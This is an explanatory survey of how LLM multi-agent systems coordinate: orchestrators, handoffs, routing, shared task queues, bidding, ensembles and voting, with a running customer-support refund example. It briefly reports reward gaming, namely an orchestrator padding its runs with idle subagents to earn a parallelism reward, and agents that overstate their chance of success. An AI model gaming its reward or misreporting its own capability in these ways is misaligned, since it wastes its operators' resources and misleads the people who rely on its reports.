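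Puppeteer chooses who acts but doesn't write the instruction. *Uno-Orchestra* (Cui, Xie and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to do both. On each turn, the model either answers directly or splits the task into subtasks, states which ones depend on others, and assigns each to a worker model and a type of operation, such as running code. Subtasks that don't depend on each other run in parallel. During training, a correct answer earns between 0.9 and 1 depending on its cost, while a wrong one earns at most 0.1, and only if the plan was in the right format, so even an expensive correct answer earns more than a cheap wrong one.

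| Orchestrator | Measure | Before training | After training | Strongest workflow baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puppeteer, large models | Average score on 4 benchmarks | 0.689 | 0.773 | 0.690 (AFlow) |
| Puppeteer, small models | Average score on 4 benchmarks | 0.627 | 0.632 | 0.536 (AFlow) |
| Uno-Orchestra | Average accuracy on 13 benchmarks | 48.1% | 77.0% | About 66% (AgentOrchestra) |

With large models, the untrained Puppeteer only matched AFlow, a method that searches for a good workflow in advance, so Puppeteer's lead over AFlow came from training. The comparison isn't quite even, because AFlow used one model while Puppeteer could choose from several. With small models, training hardly changed the average, and scores fell on two of the four benchmarks. Training helped much more when all the small agents ran on the same model, raising the average from 0.507 to 0.615.

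Uno-Orchestra's result is stronger. It beat AgentOrchestra, a hand-designed system in which a planner assigns work to specialists, by about 11 percentage points, and it cost $0.10 per question instead of $1.21. AgentOrchestra was slightly ahead on two benchmarks, GAIA and SWE-bench, which tests software repairs. Cui and colleagues also compared Uno-Orchestra with 21 other systems, including Puppeteer, whose scores average about 47%. I'd be wary of that figure, since Puppeteer's maths and knowledge scores in the comparison are identical to those of an unrelated system.

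Most of the gain came from fairly simple training. Imitating successful runs by a stronger orchestrator raised accuracy from 48.1% to 61.3%, and reinforcement learning with a single score per run raised it to 74.5%. More elaborate ways of scoring individual decisions added the last 2.5 points.

During training, the orchestrator received only anonymous labels for the workers, so it had to learn each one's strengths from results. When Cui and colleagues gave an earlier version the workers' model names, accuracy rose by less than one point in each subject area, but the cost per question rose from $0.16 to $0.82. The orchestrator had apparently learned to favour expensive models by name.

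### Which decision deserves the credit?

A single score for a run doesn't show which choices contributed to it. Suppose the support orchestrator calls the refunds agent too early, gets an error, calls billing, and then calls refunds again successfully. The customer is satisfied and the run scores 1. If every decision shares that score, training rewards the premature call as much as the useful ones.

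Puppeteer's training weights every choice in a run by the run's total reward. *MAS-Orchestra* (2026) compares several orchestrations of the same task, scoring each 1 or 0 for its final answer. This shows which orchestrations worked, but not which choices were responsible. Over enough runs, useless choices should appear in failures as well as successes, so errors in assigning credit should average out. But Zhang points out that each decision's contribution gets harder to estimate as runs get longer, and long runs with many agents also take the most computation to repeat.

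One remedy, used by *E³-Orch*, is to branch a run at the orchestrator's decisions and compare what follows. If two branches share their first three steps and call different agents at the fourth, a difference in their results is evidence about that choice, although chance in later steps can also contribute to the difference. *COLLATOR* (2026) addresses the same problem with counterfactual training, which estimates how the outcome would have changed if one decision had been different.

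Cui and colleagues also pass part of the final reward back to each turn, add small bonuses or penalties for things like repairing an error, and compare each turn with similar turns in other attempts. Adding these techniques to a version that already used branching raised accuracy by only one point but cut the cost per question by 41%. This suggests that the orchestrator had been making unnecessary calls that did little harm to the answer, and that training with a single score for the whole run was too coarse to eliminate them.

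*Orchestra-o1* (2026) instead compares individual decisions, such as whether to delegate and to which agent, with high-quality reference runs. The feedback is immediate, but it can penalise a good choice that the reference lacks. For the support customer, it is reasonable to start with either billing or account access, but the orchestrator could learn to avoid one if the reference run starts with the other.

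Rewarding intermediate behaviour can also encourage it when it doesn't help the task. Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, learned to create and direct its own subagents with a reward that combines task performance, parallel work and finishing. An orchestrator could collect the reward for parallel work by starting agents that contribute nothing. Moonshot therefore also measures "critical steps", which Zhang says separates real parallel progress from padding. Kimi K2.5 can coordinate up to 100 subagents over 1,500 steps. Most of the academic methods in Zhang's collection use runs of 10 to 100 steps, so their solutions to the credit problem may not work at Kimi K2.5's scale.

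## How do agents decide among themselves without a coordinator?

In peer-led coordination, the working agents make the scheduling decisions, each using what is in its own context. An orchestrator would instead make all of them from results that other agents send it. Peer agents can hand the conversation to another agent, route a task through a network, claim work from a shared list, or volunteer and bid for it. Most of these systems keep some central element, such as code that picks the first agent or compares the bids.

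### Handoffs

Each agent in a handoff system has transfer functions alongside its ordinary tools, typically one for each agent it may transfer to. A billing agent might have one tool that looks up invoices and another that transfers to a refunds agent. When the billing agent's model calls the transfer function, the program makes the refunds agent active, loads its instructions and tools, gives it the conversation, and runs its model. The refunds agent then replies to the customer or calls one of its own transfer functions, without returning a result to the billing agent.

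The active agent chooses which agent receives the conversation based on its instructions, the history it has received and a short description of each possible receiver. Unlike a contractor in Smith's contract net, the receiver can't refuse, so it must either handle the conversation or pass it on.

LlamaIndex, a toolkit for building agents, lets the developer list which agents each agent can transfer the conversation to. In its report-writing example, a research agent can transfer only to a writer, the writer to a reviewer or back to research, and the reviewer only to the writer. If the reviewer finds a fact missing, the conversation must go through the writer to reach the research agent. This example allows four of the six possible transfers among three agents. Ten agents have 90 possible transfers, so a developer who permits them all has far more routes to test.

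The receiving agent also needs enough of the conversation to act on. The simplest option is to send the full history, but the refunds agent may then receive login details it doesn't need. Even a "full" history may lack tool results, as in Microsoft's handoff design. Alternatively, code can filter the history before the transfer, removing certain content such as anything about passwords. A model can also summarise the conversation, but it may omit details the receiver needs. For example, "The customer was charged twice and wants a refund" is accurate but doesn't identify the duplicate charge. OpenAI's handoffs can also carry structured metadata, and a transaction number is safer in a named field than in a summary.

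Suppose a triage agent receives the message "I was charged twice and now I can't log in," and only the billing agent is allowed to transfer to refunds. The run might go as follows.

| Active agent | What it does | Who gets the conversation next |
|---|---|---|
| Triage | Reads the message | Billing |
| Billing | Finds two identical charges of $40 and reports them in the conversation | Account access, because the customer is still locked out |
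| Account access | Finds that a fraud check locked the account after the second charge, and lifts the lock | Billing |
| Billing | Tells the customer that the login works and offers to refund the second $40 | The customer |
| Billing | Receives "yes, do that" | Refunds, with the transaction number |
| Refunds | Returns the money and confirms it | The customer |

The triage agent acts only once, and the specialists make every later scheduling decision, so the system starts under central control and continues as a peer system. If the customer replies "yes, do that," the message goes straight to the agent that made the offer, which can pass it to the refunds agent along with the necessary context.

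This run is slower than the orchestrator's version because only one agent can handle the conversation at a time, while the orchestrator had the billing and account access agents work in parallel. It also depends on the billing agent reporting the duplicate charge. Without that report, the account access agent might leave the account locked.

### Local routing in AgentNet

Agents that hand off tasks usually choose the receiving agent from descriptions that a developer wrote. *AgentNet* (Yang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) describes a network whose agents also use the results of earlier tasks to decide where to send new tasks. Each agent has a router, which decides what to do with a task, and an executor, which does the work. Each agent also has a capability vector, a list of numbers that estimates how good the agent is at different kinds of work, such as reasoning or language.

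When a task arrives, the system estimates which capabilities the task needs and gives it to the agent with the closest match. This first choice is central, because one calculation compares all the agents. After that, the agent that has the task decides. Its router retrieves the most similar steps from its own past tasks, and an LLM uses them to choose one of three actions:

- execute the whole task;
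- split the task, do the part that suits the agent, and route the rest elsewhere;
- forward the task unchanged to another agent.

The run ends when one agent executes the task or when the agents have finished all its parts.

In the system Yang and colleagues designed, an agent that splits a task passes on its results but not its reasons for the split, so that its planning mistakes wouldn't spread to other agents. However, the receiving agent can't check whether the split made sense. In one of their examples, a question about the correct order of adjectives passes through five agents. The first three only forward it, the fourth works out the correct answer, and the fifth confirms it.

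After each task, the system updates the weight of every link between agents that worked together:

new *w*(*i*, *j*) = α × old *w*(*i*, *j*) + (1 − α) × *S*

Here *w*(*i*, *j*) is the weight of the link from agent *i* to agent *j*, *S* measures how well the task went after *i* passed it to *j*, and α sets how much the past counts. Links start with a weight of 1, and the system removes those that fall below a threshold. If α is 0.9, the threshold is 0.5 and a failure scores 0, seven failures in a row reduce the weight to 0.48 and remove the link. A removed link can't recover under this formula, because it carries no tasks and so gets no new scores. Capability vectors change in a similar way, so an agent that does well on logic questions tends to receive more of them.

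With GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, this learning raised accuracy on 100 reasoning questions from 76% to 86%. When Yang and colleagues tested routers that made some choices at random, choosing a random action hurt performance more than choosing a random receiver, probably because agents that run on the same model can do much of one another's work.

The printed algorithm has a flaw in how it prevents loops. It ends the run if a task reaches an agent that has already had it. But each agent that forwards a task sends it to the best match other than itself, and the first agent is the best match overall. If the first two agents both forward the task, it returns to the first and the run ends without an answer. The adjective question reached five agents, so the code that Yang and colleagues ran presumably works differently. *Degrees of Freedom in Multi-Agent Coordination* (Peng, Lin and colleagues,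 2026), which compared AgentNet with central control, describes a router that also considers link weights and neighbouring agents, neither of which the printed rule for choosing a receiver uses.

### Claiming work from a shared list

Agents can also coordinate by taking work from a shared list when they are free, without choosing one another. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems with Shared Context* (Mao, Gu and colleagues, 2026) presents a system called DeLM that works this way, running several copies of a coding agent, such as OpenAI's Codex or Anthropic's Claude Code, on the same job. Each copy has its own workspace, and they all share a task queue and a log of findings.

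At the start, one agent reserves part of the job for itself and lists other parts for its peers, or explains why the job can't be divided. If it stops before doing this, the next running agent takes over. From then on, any agent can add a task or claim an open one. The first claim wins, and an agent can hold only one unfinished claim at a time. A queue shows whether each task is open, claimed or done, and which agent owns it. Agents can also see which peers are still running.

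Agents add to the log as soon as they have something another agent could use. An entry might record a fact with its evidence, a failed approach, or a finished task, and it can include files. Agents can't edit existing entries, so an agent that finds a defect in shared work adds a new entry describing it.

When an agent needs work that a peer hasn't finished, it does something else first, then waits for a limited time. If the peer has stopped, the agent does the work itself. Each agent decides when its own solution is complete, after checking it against the original request and dealing with any reported failures that affect it. Two agents therefore produce two complete solutions, and DeLM doesn't choose between them.

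In one run, four agents were designing an optical device, and two started adjusting the same measurements. One saw in the log that the other had claimed this work, so it stopped its search and went back to a different part of the design. An orchestrator might not have noticed the overlap until both agents reported back.

Mao and colleagues tested DeLM on ten long tasks from Terminal-Bench 4.0, in which agents work through a computer's command line. They compared it with a single coding agent, the same agent using its built-in subagents, and AOrchestra, a research system with a central orchestrator.

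| System | GPT-6 Astra: accuracy | Time | Cost per task | Claude Opus 5.5: accuracy | Time | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single coding agent | 71.7% | 27 min | $9.01 | 81.7% | 131 min | $20.31 |
| With built-in subagents | 71.7% | 20 min | $25.80 | 80.0% | 139 min | $30.88 |
| AOrchestra | 70.0% | 26 min | $11.94 | 76.7% | 157 min | $24.22 |
| DeLM, two agents | 85.0% | 17 min | $13.65 | 93.3% | 65 min | $17.91 |
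| DeLM, four agents | 81.7% | 13 min | $23.90 | 89.2% | 53 min | $29.98 |

DeLM was the most accurate and the fastest with both models. Much of the time it saved came from less waiting. On one task, Claude Code's main agent spent 73% of its time waiting for subagents, compared with 2% for DeLM's agents. Four agents were faster than two but slightly less accurate, because each solution contained more work from other agents and a single defect could affect several solutions.

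Ten tasks are a small sample, and Mao and colleagues chose ones that had taken Codex at least 15 minutes. This choice favours a system designed to divide long jobs, and it may also exaggerate how slow Codex usually is. But DeLM also did well on SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of software repairs. With the smaller Gemini 3 Flash, four DeLM agents solved 66.1%, compared with 55.3% for AOrchestra.

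The researchers then removed or replaced parts of DeLM one at a time, and each change eliminated the speed gain from using a second agent. Two agents were slower than one when they couldn't see what their peers were doing, and about as fast as one without early sharing of results or with direct messages in place of the log. None of these changes lowered accuracy by more than about three points, so DeLM was still much more accurate than the single agent.

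In the support system, an exclusive claim would prevent two agents from issuing the same refund at once. But if the refunds agent returned the $40 and crashed before marking the task as done, another agent following DeLM's rule for peers that have stopped would send a second refund.

### Volunteering and taking turns

*LLM-based Multi-Agent Blackboard System for Information Discovery in Data Science* (Salemi, Parmar and colleagues, 2025) revives the blackboard for a task that suits it, finding the right files in a large collection. Each helper agent studies one group of files in advance. When the main agent needs data, it posts a request without naming a helper, and each helper decides whether it can contribute. The helpers can't read one another's responses. Only the choice of helper is peer-led, because the main agent chooses which responses to use and ends the run by submitting an answer,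 within a limit of ten actions.

With Gemini 2.5 Pro, this design averaged 28.5% on three data-science benchmarks, compared with 24.0% when the main agent called helpers by name. It cost 1.8 times as much per question. Letting the helpers decide makes sense because they have information about their files that the main agent lacks. But some of the gain may come from getting more responses. In one example, three of the eight helpers answered, and all three were needed to cover the necessary files.

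Agents can also volunteer in a fixed order. *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles* (Dochkina, 2026) tested a design in which each agent reads the finished work of those before it, then chooses a role or sits out. The run ends after the last agent's turn. With 16 agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, this design scored 0.875 on a scale from 0.25 to 1, compared with 0.767 for a coordinator that assigned all the roles at the start. In a smaller test on GPT-4.1-mini, the fixed order scored 0.724, while agents that chose their roles at the same time scored 0.503 because they often duplicated one another's work.

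Dochkina attributes the fixed order's advantage largely to each agent being able to read finished work. The coordinator's agents worked in parallel and could not see one another's results, so the test changed both who decided and what the agents read. An orchestrator that passed results along might have closed much of the gap. The tasks were also artificial, and LLMs judged the answers.

Choosing roles freely didn't help every model. In a separate comparison, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored slightly higher with free roles than with fixed ones (0.594 against 0.574), while GLM-5, an open-weight model, scored lower (0.519 against 0.574). Claude sat out 8.6% of the time and GLM-5 only 0.8%, which suggests GLM-5 was worse at recognising when it had nothing to add.

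In a group conversation, agents can compete for the next turn. In *Who Speaks Next?* (2024), characters in a murder mystery game each choose to speak or listen and rate the importance of what they would say. The character with the highest rating speaks next, and the system breaks ties at random. If everyone chooses to listen, the previous speaker continues. *Proactive Conversational Agents with Inner Thoughts* (2025) also models each agent's motivation to speak. It reports that earlier attempts to predict the next speaker from the conversation history often failed to beat a simple baseline called "repeat last".

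### Bidding and self-assessment

Bidding turns an agent's willingness to do a task into a number. In Zhou, Leonardis and Feng (2026), in *Agora*, a planner divides a problem into at most four steps, and every eligible agent reports how confident it is that it can do each one. A program corrects these reports using past results on similar tasks, calculates the bids, and gives each step to the highest bidder:

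bid = *p*^γ − β × cost

Here *p* is the corrected confidence, from 0 to 1. The exponent γ is at most 1, and a lower value reduces the effect of small differences between high confidences. The cost combines price and slowness, and β sets its weight. A central program runs the auction, but it applies a fixed rule to the agents' own estimates and does not assess which agent suits the task.

Correcting each agent's reported confidence using its past success rate can change which agent wins. Suppose two agents cost the same, and the first reports a confidence of 0.95 while the second reports 0.80. Without the correction, the first agent wins. But if the first has succeeded only 60% of the time when reporting 0.95, and the second has succeeded 75% of the time when reporting 0.80, the second is the better choice.

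Zhou and colleagues found that, without the correction, the auction did worse than a single strong model on four of five benchmarks. On MathVision, a test of visual mathematics, it scored 49.3% against the single model's 53.3%. With the correction, the auction beat the single model on all five, though by only 0.2 points on SciCode, a scientific programming test. Its 71.9% on MMLU-Pro, which covers many academic subjects, appears to include adjustments that used the correct answers. Without them it scored 70.7%, still above the single model's 68.1%. The bids also require extra calls. With ten agents and four steps, the system has to request 40 confidence estimates before any work starts.

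*Cost-Effective Communication* (2025) applies bidding to messages instead of tasks. A trained network estimates how much a message would help the team, and the agent bases its bid on that estimate relative to the message's length. This avoids relying on an agent's stated confidence, which is often unreliable.

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked agents to predict whether an agent built on the same model would complete each of 100 difficult programming tasks. The agents were overconfident even after reviewing the finished work. Those running on Gemini 3 Pro predicted success 77% of the time on average, when the true rate was 22%. Those running on GPT-5.2-Codex predicted 73%, against a true rate of 35%.

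An agent has to bid before it starts work, when it has only the task to go on. Predictions of success at that stage barely distinguished tasks the agent completed from tasks it failed. In a pair with one of each, the completed task had the higher prediction between 53% and 64% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 50% for guessing.

This second weakness is harder to correct than overconfidence. If an agent always overstates its chances by the same amount, a program can subtract the excess. But before starting, Gemini predicted a 99% chance of success on average, so it gave nearly every task the same score. After correction, its bids would reflect little more than its average success rate and its cost, which a coordinator could look up without holding an auction.

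In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) ran an experiment closer to real bidding. They offered LLMs a series of coding contracts that paid $1 for success and cost $1 for failure, and chose the contracts so that each LLM could complete about half. After a few failures, Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to accept only about half, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 barely changed its behaviour and made almost no profit. The LLMs' decisions were reasonable given their estimates of their chances of success, so better estimates should lead to better bids.

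The models in both studies date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may judge themselves better. Barkan and colleagues found that newer or larger models were not generally better at this, though successive Claude models did improve. Better self-assessment would probably help with more than bidding. *From Knowing to Acting* (2026) found that agents better at recognising when they needed a tool also completed more tasks.

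The choice is easier for the support agents because they differ mainly in their tools. The refunds agent doesn't have to estimate its skill to determine that only it can return money.

### Why stopping needs its own rule

An orchestrator can check after every step whether the whole request is complete. A peer usually decides only what to do with its current work, so a run can continue too long even if each decision looks sensible.

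Suppose every agent in a network forwards a task with probability 0.8 and otherwise does the work. If these decisions are independent, a task is forwarded four times on average (0.8 / 0.2). With a cap of five forwards, about 26% of tasks would go unfinished, because the chance that the first six decisions are all to forward is 0.8⁶. Raising the cap to ten would reduce this to about 9%. Keeping the cap at five and lowering the probability of forwarding to 0.5 works better, leaving only 1.6% unfinished.

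Real forwarding decisions aren't independent. If the billing agent's instructions send every refund request to refunds, and the refunds agent's instructions send every unconfirmed charge to billing, the two could pass a customer back and forth until they reach the cap. To prevent this, the developer could let a conversation return to an earlier agent only when it contains a new result or a new message from the user. Forbidding all returns would be too strict, because the customer with the locked account needed billing twice, and LlamaIndex's writer has to receive the report again after the review.

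The system also needs a fallback for when it reaches the cap. It could have the current agent answer with the information it has, ask the customer a question, or send the case to a person. Sending an unresolved refund to a person is probably safest.

Peers can also stop too soon. LlamaIndex's workflow runs until any agent gives a final answer. If the billing agent explains the duplicate charge before another agent has looked at the login, the run ends with half the request unanswered. To prevent this, the developer could store a list of open requests in the shared state and write code that continues the run until each one is resolved or waiting for the customer.

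Agents may stop acting before the work is finished because two of them are waiting for each other. DeLM prevents this deadlock with a time limit on waiting. The murder mystery game has the opposite problem. Its turn-taking rule makes the previous speaker continue when every character chooses to listen, so something else has to end the conversation.

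## What happens when several agents answer and one reply is needed?

Bidding relies on agents predicting how well they will do a task, and most predict badly. An ensemble agent instead chooses after the agents have done the work. It sends the same input to several agents, then selects or merges their answers. Scheduling then means deciding which agents to ask and whose answer reaches the user.

In Microsoft's *AI agent orchestration patterns*, a guide for software architects, the developer can set the list of agents in advance or let the system choose them for each input. The agents run in parallel, so the user waits for the slowest one and then for the answers to be merged. The developer pays for every answer, including those the user never receives.

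### Ways to combine the answers

Suppose the support system asks three agents whether the customer's two $40 charges are duplicates. Two answer yes, and one answers that the customer placed two orders.

| Method | What reaches the user | What it can correct | What it can't correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concatenation | Every answer, one after another | Nothing | Any error or contradiction |
| Majority vote | The most common answer | An error that only a minority of agents make | An error that most agents share |
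| Selection | The answer that a judge or scoring model rates highest | A majority error, if the judge recognises the right answer | An error in every answer |
| Synthesis | A new answer that a model writes from all the others | Gaps that another agent fills, and errors that the merging model notices | Errors that the merging model misses or adds |

Microsoft's toolkit concatenates the agents' answers by default, returning one message per agent. If two agents disagreed about whether a customer's charges were duplicates, the customer would see both answers. To reconcile them, the developer has to write a function, which according to Microsoft (2025) often uses voting, weighting or a fixed order of priority.

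Voting needs answers that a program can compare, such as a yes or no, an option letter or a number. If the billing agent reports on the charges and the account access agent reports on the lock, there is no majority. Synthesis suits that case because each answer covers a different part of the reply.

### What a majority vote can gain

Suppose three agents are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent. The majority is right when all three agents are right or exactly two are:

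0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.512 + 0.384 = 0.896

The vote is therefore right 89.6% of the time. If the agents always make the same mistakes, the vote gives the same answer as any single agent, and accuracy stays at 80%.

Real agents fall somewhere between these cases. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) uses a simple model in which all agents get certain questions wrong and their errors on the rest are independent. If these shared failures make up 10% of questions and each of three agents is right 80% of the time overall, the vote is right 86.9% of the time. Fifteen fully independent agents with the same accuracy would reach 99.6%, but with the shared failures no number of agents could exceed 90%. This limit applies to any method that outputs one of the agents' own answers, including selection by a perfect judge.

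A vote also works poorly when one agent is much better than the others. If three independent agents are right 90%, 70% and 70% of the time, the majority is right 86.8% of the time, so the strongest agent would do better alone. Chen tested all 455 combinations of three models from a pool of 15. On average, the vote scored 10 percentage points below its best member on a hard test and 2 points below on an easier one. When the models were similarly accurate, combining answers from different models beat combining repeated answers from the best one by an average of 2.7 points.

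In *Beyond Majority Voting*, Ai, Pan and colleagues (2025) designed two alternatives to the plain vote that account for differences in quality and correlation between models. Both did better than the standard methods in their tests. Having the agents debate before they vote seems less useful. According to *Debate or Vote* (2025), most of the gains credited to debate come from the vote itself. With Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, voting alone raised average accuracy on seven tests from 72.1% to 76.9%.

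### How often models make the same mistake

Using models from different companies doesn't make their errors independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. More accurate models had more correlated errors, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. A vote among the three best models available may therefore give less protection against errors than the number of models suggests.

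Newer models still have this problem. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions.

Some pairs of models make the same mistakes much more often than others. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) measures how often two models give the same wrong answer, as a share of the cases in which at least one is wrong. Among four pairs tested on graduate-level science questions, this share ranged from 2.1% to 46.5%. A developer should measure it for their own agents before relying on a vote.

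Multiple-choice tests can also make an ensemble look safer than it is, because a weak model sometimes guesses correctly from the options, which customers' questions don't include. In Chen's study, for each of 130 multiple-choice science questions, at least one of 52 models was right. When Chen removed the options from 79 questions in the same collection, every model tested failed on the same 12.7% of them.

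### Choosing an answer or writing a new one

A method that can recognise a correct minority answer could improve a lot on the Colombian result. In *When Agents Disagree*, Maryanskyy, Budnikov and Kaliyev (2026) gave 42 tasks, from coding to ethics, to Claude Opus, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, then combined the answers in three ways. They compared each result with a single answer from Claude Opus, so a score of 0.50 means no advantage.

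| Method | Win rate, original judges | Win rate, independent judges |
|---|---|---|
| Selection by a panel of judges | 0.81 | 0.61 |
| Vote among the three agents | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Synthesis | 0.18 | 0.31 |

The second column is more reliable because the original judges had also selected the winning answers, so they were partly grading their own choices. Synthesis may also have done badly because Claude Sonnet, a less capable model than Opus, wrote the merged answers. Selection is useful only when the answers differ. When all three agents ran on Claude Opus, the independent judges rated every comparison a tie.

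A judge can share the agents' errors too. Kim, Garg and colleagues found that a model used as a judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked wrong answers as correct when it would have given the same answer.

The accuracy of a synthesized reply depends heavily on the answers the merging model receives. Kim (2026), in *Where Do LLM Ensemble Gains Come From?*, tested one merging model on 200 factual questions. Alone, it was right 46.5% of the time. With answers from three weaker models, its accuracy fell to 41.5%, and with answers from three stronger ones, it rose to 62.0%. Kim also gave it one answer three times instead of once. Repetition lowered accuracy by 6.3 points when the answers came from the weaker models and raised it by 3.3 points when they came from the stronger ones. Repetition adds no evidence, so the merging model was apparently influenced by how often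 an answer appeared, which would make it vulnerable to shared errors much as voting is.

This sensitivity to quality also helps explain an earlier result. In *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2025) merged six answers from their strongest model and got a win rate of 65.7% on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of following instructions. The win rate fell to 59.1% when they merged one answer from each of six different models, probably because five of the six were weaker.

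In *An Inspectable LLM Council for Multi-Model Research Answer Aggregation*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) used 100 research questions to test whether merging answers beats the best single agent when all the agents are strong. GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5 each answered without searching the web. Grok 4.6 then sorted their claims, agreements and conflicts into notes, and a separate call to Grok wrote the final answer from the question and the notes. Another model graded the results.

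The merged answers scored 71.0 and Claude alone scored 70.5. Each scored higher on 49 questions, and they tied on two. The 95% interval for the difference runs from −0.7 to 1.6, so merging had no clear advantage over the best agent. The whole process generated about 70,000 tokens per question, compared with Claude's 24,000, and the two merging steps added eight minutes.

However, the merged answers beat GPT by 6 points and Gemini by 8. Merging could therefore be worth the cost for a developer who doesn't know beforehand which agent is strongest, though running a test like this one would usually be cheaper.

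Wu and colleagues also traced which material reached the final answer. When all three agents had met a grading criterion, the merged answer met it 99.1% of the time. When only one agent had, the rate fell to 51.1%. A large part of the reason to ask several agents is to get details that only one of them finds, and merging lost about half of these. Picking the best of the three answers for each question would have scored 72.4, but real systems don't have the grades needed to do that perfectly.

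### ORCH

*ORCH* (Zhou and Chan, 2026) describes an ensemble that follows a fixed sequence to answer questions with a single correct answer. An LLM dispatcher reads the question and writes three sub-questions, typically about checking the concept, eliminating options and checking consistency. If these look unreliable, the program substitutes three generic ones. Three agents, running on GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-chat and Grok-2, each receive the full question and one sub-question. Each writes an analysis of about 500 words and, on multiple-choice questions, ends with a provisional answer. Another LLM call, the merger, reads all three analyses and outputs one answer, which can be an option that none of the agents chose.

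The roles, the assignment of sub-questions and the tie-breaking order are fixed in this sequence, and the models run at their least random setting. If an agent fails, the merger works with the other two analyses. The same question can still get different answers over time because the companies that host the models may update them.

An optional router uses the agents' past performance to choose the dispatcher and the merger. It keeps running averages of each agent's correctness, speed, cost and reliability, and blends in the latest result after every question, much as AgentNet updates the weights of its links. A correct answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. If the latest result has a weight of 0.2, an agent whose average for correctness is 0.80 drops to 0.64 after one mistake, then rises to 0.71 after a correct answer. The router scores each agent by adding credit for correctness and subtracting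 penalties for slowness, cost and errors such as timeouts. By default all three agents still answer every question, so the router changes their roles without saving any calls. Zhou and Chan also describe a variant that asks only the two highest-scoring agents.

ORCH was tested on 300 questions from each of three benchmarks: MMLU, which covers many academic subjects; the harder MMLU-Pro; and GSM8K, a set of school maths problems.

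| Benchmark | Best single model | Majority vote | ORCH | ORCH with running averages | Time per question: vote | Time per question: ORCH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 76.7% | 74.0% | 81.3% | 82.0% | 3.0 s | 11.8 s |
| MMLU-Pro | 55.7% | 50.7% | 73.3% | 75.3% | 3.0 s | 18.3 s |
| GSM8K | 44.0% | 39.7% | 94.0% | Not reported | 3.0 s | 11.5 s |

ORCH cost about three times as much as the vote. It beat the best single model on MMLU by 14 questions out of 300, which is not statistically significant, but its leads on the other two benchmarks were far too large to be due to chance.

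But those leads probably don't come mainly from combining agents. In the vote, each agent returned only an answer, and the single models took about a second per question. ORCH's agents had 500 words to work through the problem, which matters a lot for multi-step maths. Zhou and Chan don't report results for a single model allowed to write at the same length, which would be a fairer comparison. Removing Grok-2 from ORCH lowered its MMLU-Pro score by only 3.3 points, so most of the gain remained with two agents.

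The case for the running averages is even weaker. On MMLU, the version with them got 15 questions right that the fixed version got wrong, and 13 wrong that the fixed version got right, a difference that could easily be chance. Updating the averages also requires knowing whether each answer was correct. A benchmark has an answer key, but a support system would have to rely on something like customer complaints, which arrive late and miss many errors.

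### Answering a question and issuing a refund

The question of whether the customer's second charge is a duplicate has one right answer, so it suits an ensemble. But if the agents all read the same faulty invoice record, they will make many of the same errors. Giving one agent the invoices, another the order history and a third the payment processor's log would probably help more than running them on three different models.

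The developer can also require more than a majority before the system moves money. Suppose again that each agent is right 80% of the time and that errors are independent. If the charge isn't a duplicate, a majority will wrongly call it one 10.4% of the time, but all three agents will do so only 0.8% of the time. But if the developer requires unanimity, only 51.2% of genuine duplicates will pass automatically, and a person will have to check the rest.

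If the customer agrees to a $40 refund and the system sends that message to three agents that can all return money, the customer may receive $120. The ensemble agent can still choose one confirmation to send, but the payments will already have gone out. Microsoft advises against running agents concurrently when they can't reliably coordinate changes to external systems. The support system should give the parallel agents read-only tools and determine whether the charge was a duplicate before any refund is issued. The refunds agent should then act alone, using a transaction number that lets the payment system reject a second attempt.

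## Which design gets better results when models and budgets are equal?

ORCH beat a majority vote by a wide margin, but its agents also had far more room to work through each problem. In many comparisons of multi-agent designs, the team similarly gets more model calls, longer answers or a stronger model than the system it beats. To measure the effect of the design alone, researchers have to keep the model, tools and budget the same and change only how the agents coordinate. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 come close to doing this.

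However, the studies use "peer" control to mean different things. In one, three agents debate until they agree on an answer, so every agent acts in every round. In another, an agent with a task does it, splits it or forwards it, as in AgentNet. Results for one kind of peer control may therefore not hold for another. Neither study tests handoffs between specialists with different tools, which a support system would use.

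### One agent against four kinds of team

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compares a single agent with four team designs, all using the same prompts and tools. The revised version covers 260 combinations of model, design and benchmark.

| Design | How the agents work |
|---|---|
| Single agent | One agent does everything |
| Independent | Three agents work alone, and a program joins their answers without comparing them |
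| Central | An orchestrator divides the work among three agents and reviews what they return |
| Peer | Three agents debate over several rounds and settle on an answer |
| Hybrid | An orchestrator directs the agents, which can also message one another |

The models include GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, all now more than a year old. Four of the benchmarks used 50 to 100 tasks each. The other two, SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, used only 20, so a model's score on either could easily be off by 20 percentage points.

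The next table gives the single agent's average success rate and the relative change with each kind of team. On the finance benchmark, for example, +80.8% means a rise from 34.9% to 63.1%. The last two rows are averages of the published results for each model.

| Benchmark | Single agent | Central | Peer | Independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent (financial research) | 34.9% | +80.8% | +74.5% | +57% |
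| BrowseComp-Plus (web browsing) | 31.8% | +0.2% | +9.2% | −35% |
| Workbench (office tasks) | 62.9% | −1.2% | +5.6% | −11% |
| PlanCraft (planning in Minecraft) | 56.8% | −50.3% | −41.5% | −70% |
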